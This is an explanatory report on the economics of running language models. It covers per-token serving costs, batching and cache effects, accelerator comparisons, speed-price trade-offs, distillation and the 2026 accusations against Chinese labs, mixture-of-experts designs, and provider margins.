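Using the wrong rate of price decline can lead to large errors. If spending on AI services doubled in a year, the matched-model rate would imply that customers bought 2.1 times as much, the hedonic rate 3.3 times and the 13-fold rate 26 times. The last figure would be right only if the prices customers paid had fallen as fast as the lowest price available for a given level of capability.

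## What it costs to generate a token, and how speed changes the cost

All the estimates so far describe prices. The underlying cost of running a model depends mostly on how many tokens an accelerator (a chip built for AI calculations, usually a graphics processing unit, or GPU) can generate in an hour.

### The cost formula

A request goes through two phases. During prefill, the accelerator processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, because it has them all from the start. During decode, it generates the output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

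At every decode step, the accelerator has to read the model's weights (its parameters) from memory. It also reads the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far so that the accelerator doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Each request has its own KV cache, but all requests share the same weights, so providers process many requests together in a batch. Reading the weights once then produces a new token for every request in the batch.

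The accelerator can read and calculate at the same time, so whichever takes longer sets the pace:

**time per step ≈ the larger of (W + b × K) / M and 2 × N × b / C**

- W is the size of the weights in bytes.
- b is the number of requests in the batch.
- K is the size of one request's KV cache in bytes.
- M is the memory bandwidth, in bytes per second.
- N is the number of parameters each token uses (all of them, except in a mixture-of-experts model).
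- C is the arithmetic rate, in operations per second. The 2 is there because each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition.

Each step produces b tokens, so:

**cost per million output tokens = 1,000,000 × (hourly cost / 3,600) × time per step / b**

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) starts from the same formula without the cache term, then adds the cache and the communication between chips.

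A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each has 70 GB of weights. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists NVIDIA's H200 accelerator with 141 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 4.8 TB per second. With one request, reading the weights for each token takes 14.6 milliseconds, so the accelerator generates 69 tokens a second. If the accelerator costs $3 an hour, a million tokens cost about $12.

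Now suppose there are 64 requests, each with about 1,000 tokens of text. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, their caches take up 21 GB. Each step takes 19 milliseconds, only 30% longer than before, and produces 64 tokens instead of one.

| Batch | KV cache | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 1 GB | 69 | 69 | $12 |
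| 8 | 3 GB | 66 | 530 | $1.58 |
| 64 | 21 GB | 53 | 3,400 | $0.25 |
| 200 | 66 GB | 35 | 7,100 | $0.12 |

The arithmetic takes less time than the reading in all of these cases. An H200 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the calculations take 4.5 milliseconds for a batch of 64 and 14 milliseconds for a batch of 200, where the reading takes twice as long. Real costs would be higher, because chips don't reach their rated speeds (Erdil assumes 75% for bandwidth and 70% for arithmetic) and because demand is too low at some hours to fill the batches.

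Long contexts are much more expensive. If each request has 10,000 tokens of text, only 21 requests fit in memory and the cost rises to $1.15 per million tokens. With 100,000 tokens, only two fit, and the cost returns to about $12. AI agents often have contexts this long. In the coding and office sessions that NVIDIA (2026) describes, the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the agent's first response to about 200,000 by its 300th.

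The formula also helps explain why output tokens cost more than input tokens. Prefill processes many tokens each time it reads the weights, so its speed is limited by arithmetic. If the example accelerator ran at half its rated arithmetic speed, it would process about 7,000 input tokens a second, at $0.12 per million. Erdil estimates that arithmetic utilization is three to five times lower when decoding short contexts at practical speeds than during prefill. GPT-6.2 Astra's output price is five times its input price, at the top of that range.

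### How serving software cuts the cost

Because the arithmetic units are idle much of the time, most improvements in serving software either fit more requests into a batch or generate more tokens per memory read.

Continuous batching keeps the batch full. The system can admit new requests and return finished ones at every step, as IntuitionLabs' *GPU Inference Performance* (2026) explains. A simpler system starts 64 requests together and waits for the longest answer to finish before it starts any more. If answer lengths are spread evenly between zero and 1,000 tokens, about half the places in the simpler system's batch are empty on average. In the example, filling them would cut the cost per token by a little over 40%.

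Paged cache memory allows larger batches. Without it, a system has to reserve enough memory for the longest text each request might reach. If it reserves room for 4,000 tokens per request and requests use only 1,000, the accelerator can hold 54 requests at once, and the cost is $0.28 per million tokens. A paged system allocates memory in small blocks as the text grows, so the accelerator can hold the 200 requests in the last row of the table, at $0.12 per million tokens.

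Requests that begin with the same text can share blocks, so the system doesn't have to process that text again. This is why providers can sell cached input so cheaply, but they need somewhere to keep the cache between requests. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by WEKA, which sells data storage, and the cloud company Nebius. They ran 512 coding-agent sessions at a time on eight B300 GPUs for eight hours. When they kept the cache only in GPU memory, 60% of the prefill work was spent reprocessing text. Adding shared flash storage for the cache raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold and increased the share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%.

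Compressing the cache reduces K. In the example, storing the cache at 8 bits instead of 16 would let 400 requests fit and double the output to about 14,000 tokens a second. The arithmetic would then take as long as the reading, so further compression would save almost nothing at this context length. Some models have a smaller cache by design. Erdil compares Mistral Large 2, which needs about 360 KB of cache per token of text, with DeepSeek-V3, which needs about 60 KB. At a context of 100,000 tokens, Mistral Large 2 reads 36 GB of cache for each new token. On an H100, NVIDIA's earlier accelerator, rented at $2 an hour, that reading alone costs $6.06 per million tokens. DeepSeek-V3 saves memory by storing a compressed version of the cache, but using that version takes several times as much arithmetic, which can become the limit at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

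Lower numerical precision shrinks the weights. Erdil's full model, which also assumes H100s at $2 an hour, gives these results for Llama 3 70B:

| Weights | Cost per million output tokens | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | $0.70 | 83 |
| 8-bit | $0.37 | 99 |
| 4-bit | $0.23 | 122 |

Rounding the weights can make a model less accurate, so a provider that sells a 4-bit version under the original name may be selling a little less capability at the lower price.

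Speculative decoding produces several tokens per reading of the weights. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one step. The system accepts each guess with a probability that depends on how likely both models thought it was, and at the first rejection it draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. The output then has exactly the same statistical distribution as if the large model had generated it alone. If the system accepts each guess with probability α and the small model makes g guesses at a time, the expected number of tokens per step is:

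**(1 − α^g) / (1 − α)**

With an acceptance rate of α = 0.8 and g = 4 guessed tokens, each pass of the large model produces about 3 tokens on average. The gain in speed is less than threefold because the small model also takes time to run. At 80% acceptance and a fixed cost per token, Erdil finds that speculative decoding makes Llama 3 70B 66% faster and doubles the speed of the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It works best when the arithmetic units are partly idle. In a very large batch, arithmetic limits the speed, so every rejected guess uses computing time that could have served another customer.

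Running prefill and decode on different machines prevents them from delaying each other. A 50,000-token prompt would need at least 3.5 seconds of arithmetic on the example accelerator, and if the two phases share it, everyone else in the batch could be waiting that long for their next token. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) lists this separation as one of the main techniques at leading AI companies. But the system then has to send the cache, which is 16 GB for that prompt, from one machine to another. According to Nexithon Technologies, a paper on a serving system called TaiChi found that separating the phases works better when users need the later tokens quickly, but keeping them together works better when users need the first token quickly. TaiChi combines the two approaches, and it served up to 40% more requests within its time limits than the better of the two.

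Together, such changes can have a large effect even on the same hardware. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) reports that AMD's MI355X accelerator generated 192 tokens a second with the model Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and 3,660 in May, after three changes to an open-source serving program. The 19-fold gain mostly reflects how badly the original software used the chip. Better-established systems have also improved, though the figures come from companies with a commercial interest in them. IT-Online reports NVIDIA's claim that its software became up to five times faster on the GB200 in four months for work that needs quick responses. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) claims three times the peak output of vLLM, a widely used open-source program, on the same B200 chips.

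### What newer accelerators add

Buyers often compare AI chips by arithmetic speed. Epoch AI found that, by this measure, the performance per dollar of chips sold grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. But arithmetic speed was never the limit in the worked example, so comparing chips this way can miss much of what makes a chip good at inference.

The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic rate, but the H200 can serve many more requests at the same speed. The H100 has 80 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second. After loading the 70 GB model, it has room for the caches of about 30 requests of 1,000 tokens, and it generates 42 tokens a second for each. By the formula, the H200 could serve about 135 such requests at that speed, or 4.5 times as many, although its bandwidth is only 1.4 times as high.

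A provider can partly make up for a chip's small memory by splitting the weights across several chips, so that each has less to store and read. The chips then have to exchange results several times for every layer of the model, so performance also depends on the links between them. Wing VC cites SemiAnalysis measurements of DeepSeek R1 on NVIDIA's B200, in which each chip generated 941 tokens a second in a standard server with eight GPUs and 4,130 in a rack that links 72 of them.

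Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to take account of these differences. It models memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Nexithon Technologies reports its main results for agentic work:

- NVIDIA's GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, but only 2.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed.
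- A GB300 in a 72-GPU rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a server with eight GPUs, although the two use the same generation of silicon.

The index is a model, so its results depend on the workload it assumes. For agents with long contexts, a 25-fold gain is plausible, because a chip with too little memory can hold only one or two requests at a time. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a similar gap on an Artificial Analysis benchmark that counts the active agents a system can support. (Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and H200.) The gain for short chatbot questions would probably be smaller. A GB300 costs more per hour than an H100, so the cost per token falls by a smaller factor than capacity rises.

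A benchmark that runs real models can still mislead if its requests are unrealistic. Until 2026, most serving tests used single requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a test built from real coding-agent sessions, with contexts of up to a million tokens. More than 95% of the input in those sessions is already cached, so storing and retrieving cached data efficiently matters much more than in the older tests.

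### The trade between speed and price

The same formula shows how much more a provider has to charge for faster output. Let s be the number of tokens per second that each user receives. The accelerator reads the weights s times a second, which takes up W × s of its bandwidth. It can use the rest to read caches, and each new token requires K bytes of cache. When memory is the limit:

**total tokens per second = (M − W × s) / K**

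In the example, the highest possible speed is M / W, or 69 tokens a second. At half that speed, half the bandwidth is left for the caches and the cost is $0.11 per million tokens. At 90% of the highest speed, a tenth of the bandwidth is left and the cost is $0.57, so generating tokens 1.8 times as fast costs about five times as much per token.

Measurements show a similar trade, although its size depends on the chip. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* gives the output per GPU for DeepSeek V4 Pro in July 2026 when each user receives 75 tokens a second, and SemiAnalysis also gives it for 100 tokens a second:

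| Accelerator | Output per GPU at 75 per user | Output per GPU at 100 per user | Increase in cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 255 | 117 | 2.2-fold |
| B300 | 247 | 193 | 1.3-fold |
| MI355X | 91 | 57 | 1.6-fold |

The B200 and the B300 are about equally good at the lower speed, but the B300 is well ahead at the higher one. The result of comparing two chips therefore depends heavily on the speed chosen. In the formula, a new chip with 25% more bandwidth produces 1.5 times the old chip's output at half the old chip's top speed, and 3.5 times its output at 90% of that speed.

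*Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) claimed in August 2026 that Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's newest system, had up to 30 times the output per megawatt of the GB300 and a cost per token up to 35 times lower. In November, NVIDIA published provisional results from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. When each user received at least 50 tokens a second from the model Kimi K3, Vera Rubin's output was about 11 times the GB300's per kilowatt and 28 times per chip. Nearly all of the 28-fold difference comes from batch size. The GB300 system ran 48 requests at once on 48 chips, while the Rubin system ran 1,024 on 32. The GB300 was probably close to its limit at 50 tokens a second, so the gap is likely to be smaller for users who accept slower output.

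The same system can look fast under a light load or cheap under a heavy one. Nexithon Technologies reports that a Vera Rubin system handling five requests at once generated 161 tokens a second for each, or 804 in total. With 1,536 requests, it generated nearly 49,000 tokens a second in total but only 32 for each user. At the light load, 90% of requests received their first token within 0.2 seconds, compared with 9.2 seconds at the heavy load. Some buyers therefore now look at goodput, the number of requests per second that finish within set time limits. Beyond a certain load, goodput falls even though total output is still rising.

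### Why extra chips give limited extra speed

A provider can generate tokens faster than one accelerator allows by splitting the model across several, so that each has fewer weights to read. Erdil cites an argument by Steinhardt (2022) that, if communication between accelerators took no time, each doubling of the cost per token would make generation four times as fast, without limit.

Communication delays between chips prevent this. A conventional model needs about four exchanges between chips per layer, and a 70-billion-parameter model like Llama 3 has 80 layers, so each token requires about 320 exchanges. Erdil assumes each exchange takes at least about 7 microseconds, so a token would take at least about 2.2 milliseconds even if the chips could read the weights instantly. Adding chips shortens the time spent reading weights but tends to lengthen the exchanges, so beyond a certain number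 of chips, generation slows down. In Erdil's full model, Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights reaches a maximum of 152 tokens a second on 24 H100s, without speculative decoding.

Erdil also derives a rule of thumb that a conventional model's maximum speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its size, so a model with a quarter of the parameters can run about twice as fast. The rule agrees well with published speeds for models between 8 billion and 540 billion parameters.

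Specialised chips from Groq and Cerebras keep the weights on the chip itself instead of in separate memory modules. *Inference economics of language models* gives the bandwidth of a Groq chip as up to 80 TB per second, 24 times that of an H100, while *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* gives 150 TB per second. But the chip in Erdil's comparison holds only about 230 MB, so the 70 GB model in the example would need more than 300 of them. In 2024, Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the fastest NVIDIA-based one, which is further evidence that bandwidth isn't the main limit at high speeds. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* makes the same point about GPUs, whose memory bandwidth has risen two- to three-fold with each generation while the delay before each read begins has not improved.

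These chips are now part of the mainstream market. Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, notes that Cerebras runs models for OpenAI and that NVIDIA took over Groq's chip team in a $20 billion deal. Other chips compete mainly on cost. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times the GB300's performance per dollar, although the GB300 produced its first token sooner. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), which announces a benchmark covering both GPUs and newer designs, reports its researchers' conclusion that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest.

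### Fast modes and waiting time

Providers have begun to sell faster output at higher prices. OpenAI, for example, offers fast modes for GPT-6.2 Astra at two and three times the standard rates. The formula predicts higher prices for speed, and the B200 figures show that a third more speed can more than double the cost. A fast mode at twice the price could therefore cost the provider about twice as much to run, or it could have a higher margin.

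Customers seem to value speed highly. Erdil estimated how highly from the speeds that providers chose to offer in 2024. In the best fit, a token's value rises with the cube of its speed, so customers would pay eight times as much for output twice as fast. On that assumption, a fast mode at twice the price is worth buying if it is at least 26% faster, and one at three times the price if it is at least 44% faster. The estimate is rough because it treats all customers as alike, when a programmer waiting for an agent may gain a lot from speed and an overnight job gains nothing.

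For a fixed capability, speed seems to have improved much less than price. Llama 3.3 70B matched GPT-4 on WeirdML, and Erdil modelled GPT-4 and a model of Llama's size on the same H100s. With speculative decoding, GPT-4 generated 61 tokens a second at $4.53 per million tokens, while the Llama-sized model generated 107 at $0.27, making it 17 times cheaper but less than twice as fast. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design, so Erdil used an outside analysis of it.

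Reasoning can cancel the gain in speed altogether. The time a user waits for a complete answer is:

**waiting time = time to first token + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) / tokens per second**

Not counting the time to the first token, a 500-token answer takes 8 seconds at 61 tokens a second and 5 seconds at 107. If the faster model first generates 3,600 reasoning tokens, the answer takes 38 seconds. To finish in 8 seconds, the model would have to generate 500 tokens a second, far above the maximum Erdil calculates for a model of this size on H100s. A larger batch doesn't help, because each reasoning token depends on the ones before it.

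Reasoning also makes each token slower and more expensive, because the reasoning text adds to the KV cache. If the 64 requests in the worked example averaged 3,000 tokens each instead of 1,000, the speed for each user would fall from 53 tokens a second to 36, and the cost would rise from $0.25 to $0.36 per million tokens. The delay is shorter when a strong new model needs little reasoning to match an old score.

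## Getting the same capability from a smaller model

Better chips and serving software make a given model cheaper to run, but a developer can also replace the model with a smaller one that performs as well. If the smaller model has fewer active parameters (those used to process each token), the accelerator does less calculation and reads less data per token. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter example model with one of 7 billion would cut the cost of serving one request at a time from $12 per million tokens to $1.20. In an analysis of prices from mid-2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues call the number of active parameters the most important factor in what a model costs to serve.

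### Distillation

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The original method uses the teacher's probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary text shows only the token that the writer chose, but the teacher's probabilities also show which alternatives were reasonable. The developer adjusts the student to minimise

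**loss = −Σ p(x) × ln q(x)**

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and q(x) is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The loss is 0.89. It reaches its minimum of 0.80 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

This method needs the teacher's full probabilities, which companies rarely provide for closed models. The alternative is to train the student on text the teacher generates, including its reasoning, which requires only ordinary customer access. Ahead of AI, a machine-learning newsletter, notes that most people now call this distillation, though it isn't distillation in the traditional sense.

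The best-known test of the second method dates from January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had built a large reasoning model, R1, mostly with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two ways of training Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller model from Alibaba. RL alone brought it to 47% on the 2024 AIME exams. Fine-tuning it on R1's outputs instead brought it to 72.6%, not far below R1's own 79.8%.

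The distilled model is also much cheaper to run. DeepInfra lists *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B* at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.15 per million output tokens, while DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1 at launch. Model size explains only part of this 7- to 15-fold gap, because the prices come from different sellers at different times.

Distillation can work with very little data. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes fine-tuning the same Qwen model on R1's answers to 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. The fine-tuned model beat versions trained with RL alone, which usually takes far more data and computation.

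By 2026 the contest was closer. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares several methods on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter student. The training problems were mathematical, but these scores are from LiveCodeBench, a programming test:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5% |
| On-policy distillation | 53.1% |
| RL | 52.8% |
| On-policy distillation and RL as separate objectives | 52.2% |
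| Distilled RL | 56.0% |

In on-policy distillation, the student model generates the answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token. Distilled RL uses the teacher's preferences to decide how much each token contributes to the RL training signal. The middle three scores are too close to rank. Distillation may have lost its clear advantage over RL because the teacher in the main experiments had only 8 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion.

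A student model mainly learns the skills that its training examples cover. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the results competitive with ChatGPT, but the small models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples barely covered. Reasoning skills seem to transfer better, since training on mathematics also improved programming. Factual knowledge is harder to transfer because a small model has less room to store it. A distilled model can therefore match an older one on a mathematics benchmark, and set the price of that score, while being worse at many other tasks.

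### The accusations against Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, partly through resellers that help them get around regional restrictions. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

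OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

China rejected the advisory. A foreign ministry spokesperson told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. Chen and Li added that the advisory gave no evidence.

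Moonshot had faced a similar accusation in July, when White House adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that it had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that AI experts objected, pointing out that a model's output is not copyrighted. A Moonshot employee noted that Fable 5 became public only two weeks before K3 came out.

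Neither side's case is fully convincing. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3, but most of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after the original R1 and V3. DeepSeek could have used these later models only for updates. The Moonshot employee's reply also has a gap. Two weeks is far too short to train a frontier model from scratch but may be enough to fine-tune a nearly finished one, given how much 920 examples achieved.

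Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competing ones. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026), a Reuters investigation, a US official says Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models, but two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the official is right, blocking distillation would probably slow the price decline for new capabilities, because competitors would have to develop more of them independently.

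### Training a small model for longer

A developer can also make up for a smaller model by training it on more data. This may raise the cost of training, but it lowers the cost of every token the model later processes. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six, because calculating the adjustments to the parameters costs about twice as much as running the model. Over the model's life:

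**total operations ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T**

Here N is the number of active parameters, D is the number of training tokens and T is the number of tokens the model processes for customers.

Hoffmann and colleagues found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the best performance for a fixed amount of training computation. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that is 1.4 trillion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the underlying formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), and by their version a model half the size would need about 3.7 trillion tokens to predict text equally well. If each model then processes 20 trillion tokens for customers, the totals, in trillions of trillions of operations, are:

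- 70 billion parameters: 0.59 for training + 2.80 for use = 3.39
- 35 billion parameters: 0.78 for training + 1.40 for use = 2.18

The smaller model costs about a third more to train but 36% less overall. It breaks even after 2.7 trillion tokens of use, which a popular model can reach quickly. Chen and Li report that a model from the Chinese company Tencent processed 14.7 trillion tokens in one week on OpenRouter alone. At that rate, the smaller model would break even in under two days, or in about two weeks if 90% of the tokens were cached input that needed almost no computation.

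This approach has a limit. By the same formula, a 17.5-billion-parameter model would need about 29 trillion training tokens, and its total would be higher than either of the others. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of data would be enough. Still, developers have trained models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

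### Mixture of experts

In a conventional "dense" model, every token uses nearly all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into many separate blocks, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts and selects the few with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs:

**output = Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(x)**

Here x is the layer's input for that token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ is that expert's weight based on the router's score, and the sum covers only the selected experts. Developers train the router and the experts together, without assigning subjects to the experts.

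DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) describes this as an 18-fold reduction in computation per token. That figure compares V3 with a dense model of the same total size. A dense model could probably match V3's performance with fewer than 671 billion parameters, so the saving at a fixed capability is smaller.

The provider still has to keep all the parameters in memory, because any token might need any expert. At 8 bits each, V3's weights take up 671 GB, so they need at least five H200s before counting any cache. Serving one request means reading only about 37 GB of weights per token, but other requests need other experts. Most of V3's layers have 256 experts to choose from, and the router selects eight for each token. If its choices were random, the share of experts in use with b requests in the batch would be:

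**1 − (1 − 8/256)^b**

By this estimate, the system reads 3% of the expert weights at each step for one request, 22% for eight and 87% for 64. Even at 64 requests, each expert processes only two tokens on average. Giving each expert 64 tokens would take a batch of 2,048 requests, so the design suits large providers with heavy traffic.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues compared open-weight dense and mixture-of-experts models on GPQA Diamond. Dense models gave the best value at the lowest scores, but never answered much more than 60% of the questions correctly. Mixture-of-experts models made up much of the cost-performance frontier at moderate and high cost, and their advantage seemed to grow as scores rose. The paper suggests that dense models did better at low scores because experts may need a minimum size to be useful, and because routing and communication between chips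 add costs that matter more in small-scale use. It also cautions that the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had better data and training, so the comparison can't show how much of their advantage came from the design.

### Capability per parameter

Xiao and colleagues combined the effects of all these methods in one measure in *Densing law of LLMs* (2025), published in Nature Machine Intelligence:

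**capability density = effective parameters / actual parameters**

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same benchmark scores. Its density is that number divided by its actual parameter count, so a 4-billion-parameter model that performs as well as an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Xiao and colleagues found that the highest density among open-weight models doubled about every 3.5 months, or grew nearly 11-fold a year. At that rate, matching a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 6.5 billion parameters a year later.

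A related measure, catch-up algorithmic progress, is how much the training computation needed to reach an already achieved level of capability falls each year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year between 2012 and 2023. They considered only pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text.

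A later analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 gave much faster rates. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's overall index, it tracked the least training computation any model had used to reach that score. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold. One critic objected that the method was unreliable because the rates for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had made the starting points too high. Removing them lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold.

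The critic and the analyst disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up progress. Asked about one score, the critic predicted a decline of about 13-fold over the following year, and the analyst predicted 20-fold. A decline of 10- to 20-fold a year therefore seems a reasonable but very uncertain central estimate for those years.

A model that takes less computation to train to a given capability is not always cheaper to use. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress lowers the price of inference only about 3-fold a year. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, came out seven and a half months after the dense Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model took about a tenth of the training computation and scored higher, but it cost more to use because it generated many more tokens per answer at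 a similar price per token.

Training aimed at benchmarks could inflate both capability density and catch-up progress. Suppose doubling the size of a reference model adds four points to its score. If practice on similar questions adds four points to a small model's score without making it more capable in general, its measured density doubles, equivalent to 3.5 months of progress. Both measures also follow only the most efficient model at each date, so they are as vulnerable to inflated scores as the threshold method. New benchmarks reduce the risk of leaked questions but can still exaggerate progress, because many test skills, such as using software tools, that developers rarely taught older models.

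## Competition, margins and the share of each cause in the decline

Cheaper hardware, better serving software and smaller models lower prices only if providers pass the savings on. Prices can also fall because margins shrink, so dividing the decline among its causes requires some idea of what providers earn on each token.

The margin on a token is the share of its price left after the cost of generating it. If a provider charges $10 for tokens that cost $4 to generate, the margin is 60%. The company's profit is what remains after it also pays for training, research, salaries and everything else. A provider that sold $1 billion of tokens at a 60% margin and spent $1.5 billion on those other things would lose $900 million, but it could eliminate the loss by selling more tokens. A provider that sold tokens for less than they cost to generate would lose more with every sale, so it could not keep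 its prices that low unless its costs fell.

### What providers earn on a token

The most detailed public figures come from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025), which covers 24 hours at the end of February 2025. DeepSeek used an average of about 227 servers, each with eight NVIDIA H800 GPUs. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, they cost $87,072 for the day. DeepSeek then worked out what it would have earned by charging R1's list prices for every token:

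| Tokens | Billions | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| New input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $368,000 |
| Total | 776 | | $562,000 |

DeepSeek called this a profit margin of 545%, dividing profit by cost. As a share of revenue, the margin is 85%. It doesn't depend much on the assumed rent and would still be 69% at $4 per GPU-hour.

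The revenue figure is much more doubtful. DeepSeek acknowledged that its real income was far lower, because many of the tokens came from the cheaper V3 model, the website and app were free, and API customers paid less at night. The service needed to collect at least 15% of the theoretical revenue to cover its GPU costs, and DeepSeek did not say how much it collected. The disclosure is good evidence that R1's list price was several times its serving cost, but not that the service as a whole made money.

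Competition between hosts should push the price of an open-weight model towards the cost of running it. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026), which tracks one listed price per model on the OpenRouter marketplace, suggests that prices follow costs only loosely. Llama 3.3 70B cost $0.10 for input and $0.32 for output at the end of October, and $0.59 and $0.79 a month later. The earlier worked example estimated the cost of serving a model of this size on a busy, efficiently run accelerator at about $0.12 for input and $0.12 to $0.25 for output. By that estimate, the October price left little or no margin and the November price left a large one. Another open-weight model, GLM 5.3 Flash, fell from $0.15 to about $0.02 for input during October and was back at $0.15 by the end of November. Serving costs don't change that much within weeks, so at least some of these prices were far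 from cost.

Anthropic's securities filing gives a rough lower limit on a leading closed provider's margin over the compute used to serve customers. The company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026). That left 42% of revenue, but some of the spending paid for training and research, so the margin over serving compute must have been higher. The same calculation gives 52% for the second quarter, when revenue was 2.08 times compute spending, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra.

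PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated a gross margin of about 44% for that second quarter before Anthropic published its accounts. That now looks too low, unless costs other than compute took up at least another 8% of revenue. The highest figure, 85%, comes from the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that is the margin over serving costs, and if it held in the third quarter, only about a quarter of Anthropic's compute spending went on serving customers. The full range, from 42% to 85%, is well above zero.

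OpenAI's figures don't allow even a rough limit. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's account of investor documents, gives third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay but includes training and research, so OpenAI could still earn a healthy margin on every token. Leaked accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. Computing was therefore probably most of the direct cost of providing the service, but neither report gives the cost of serving a token.

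### Subscriptions

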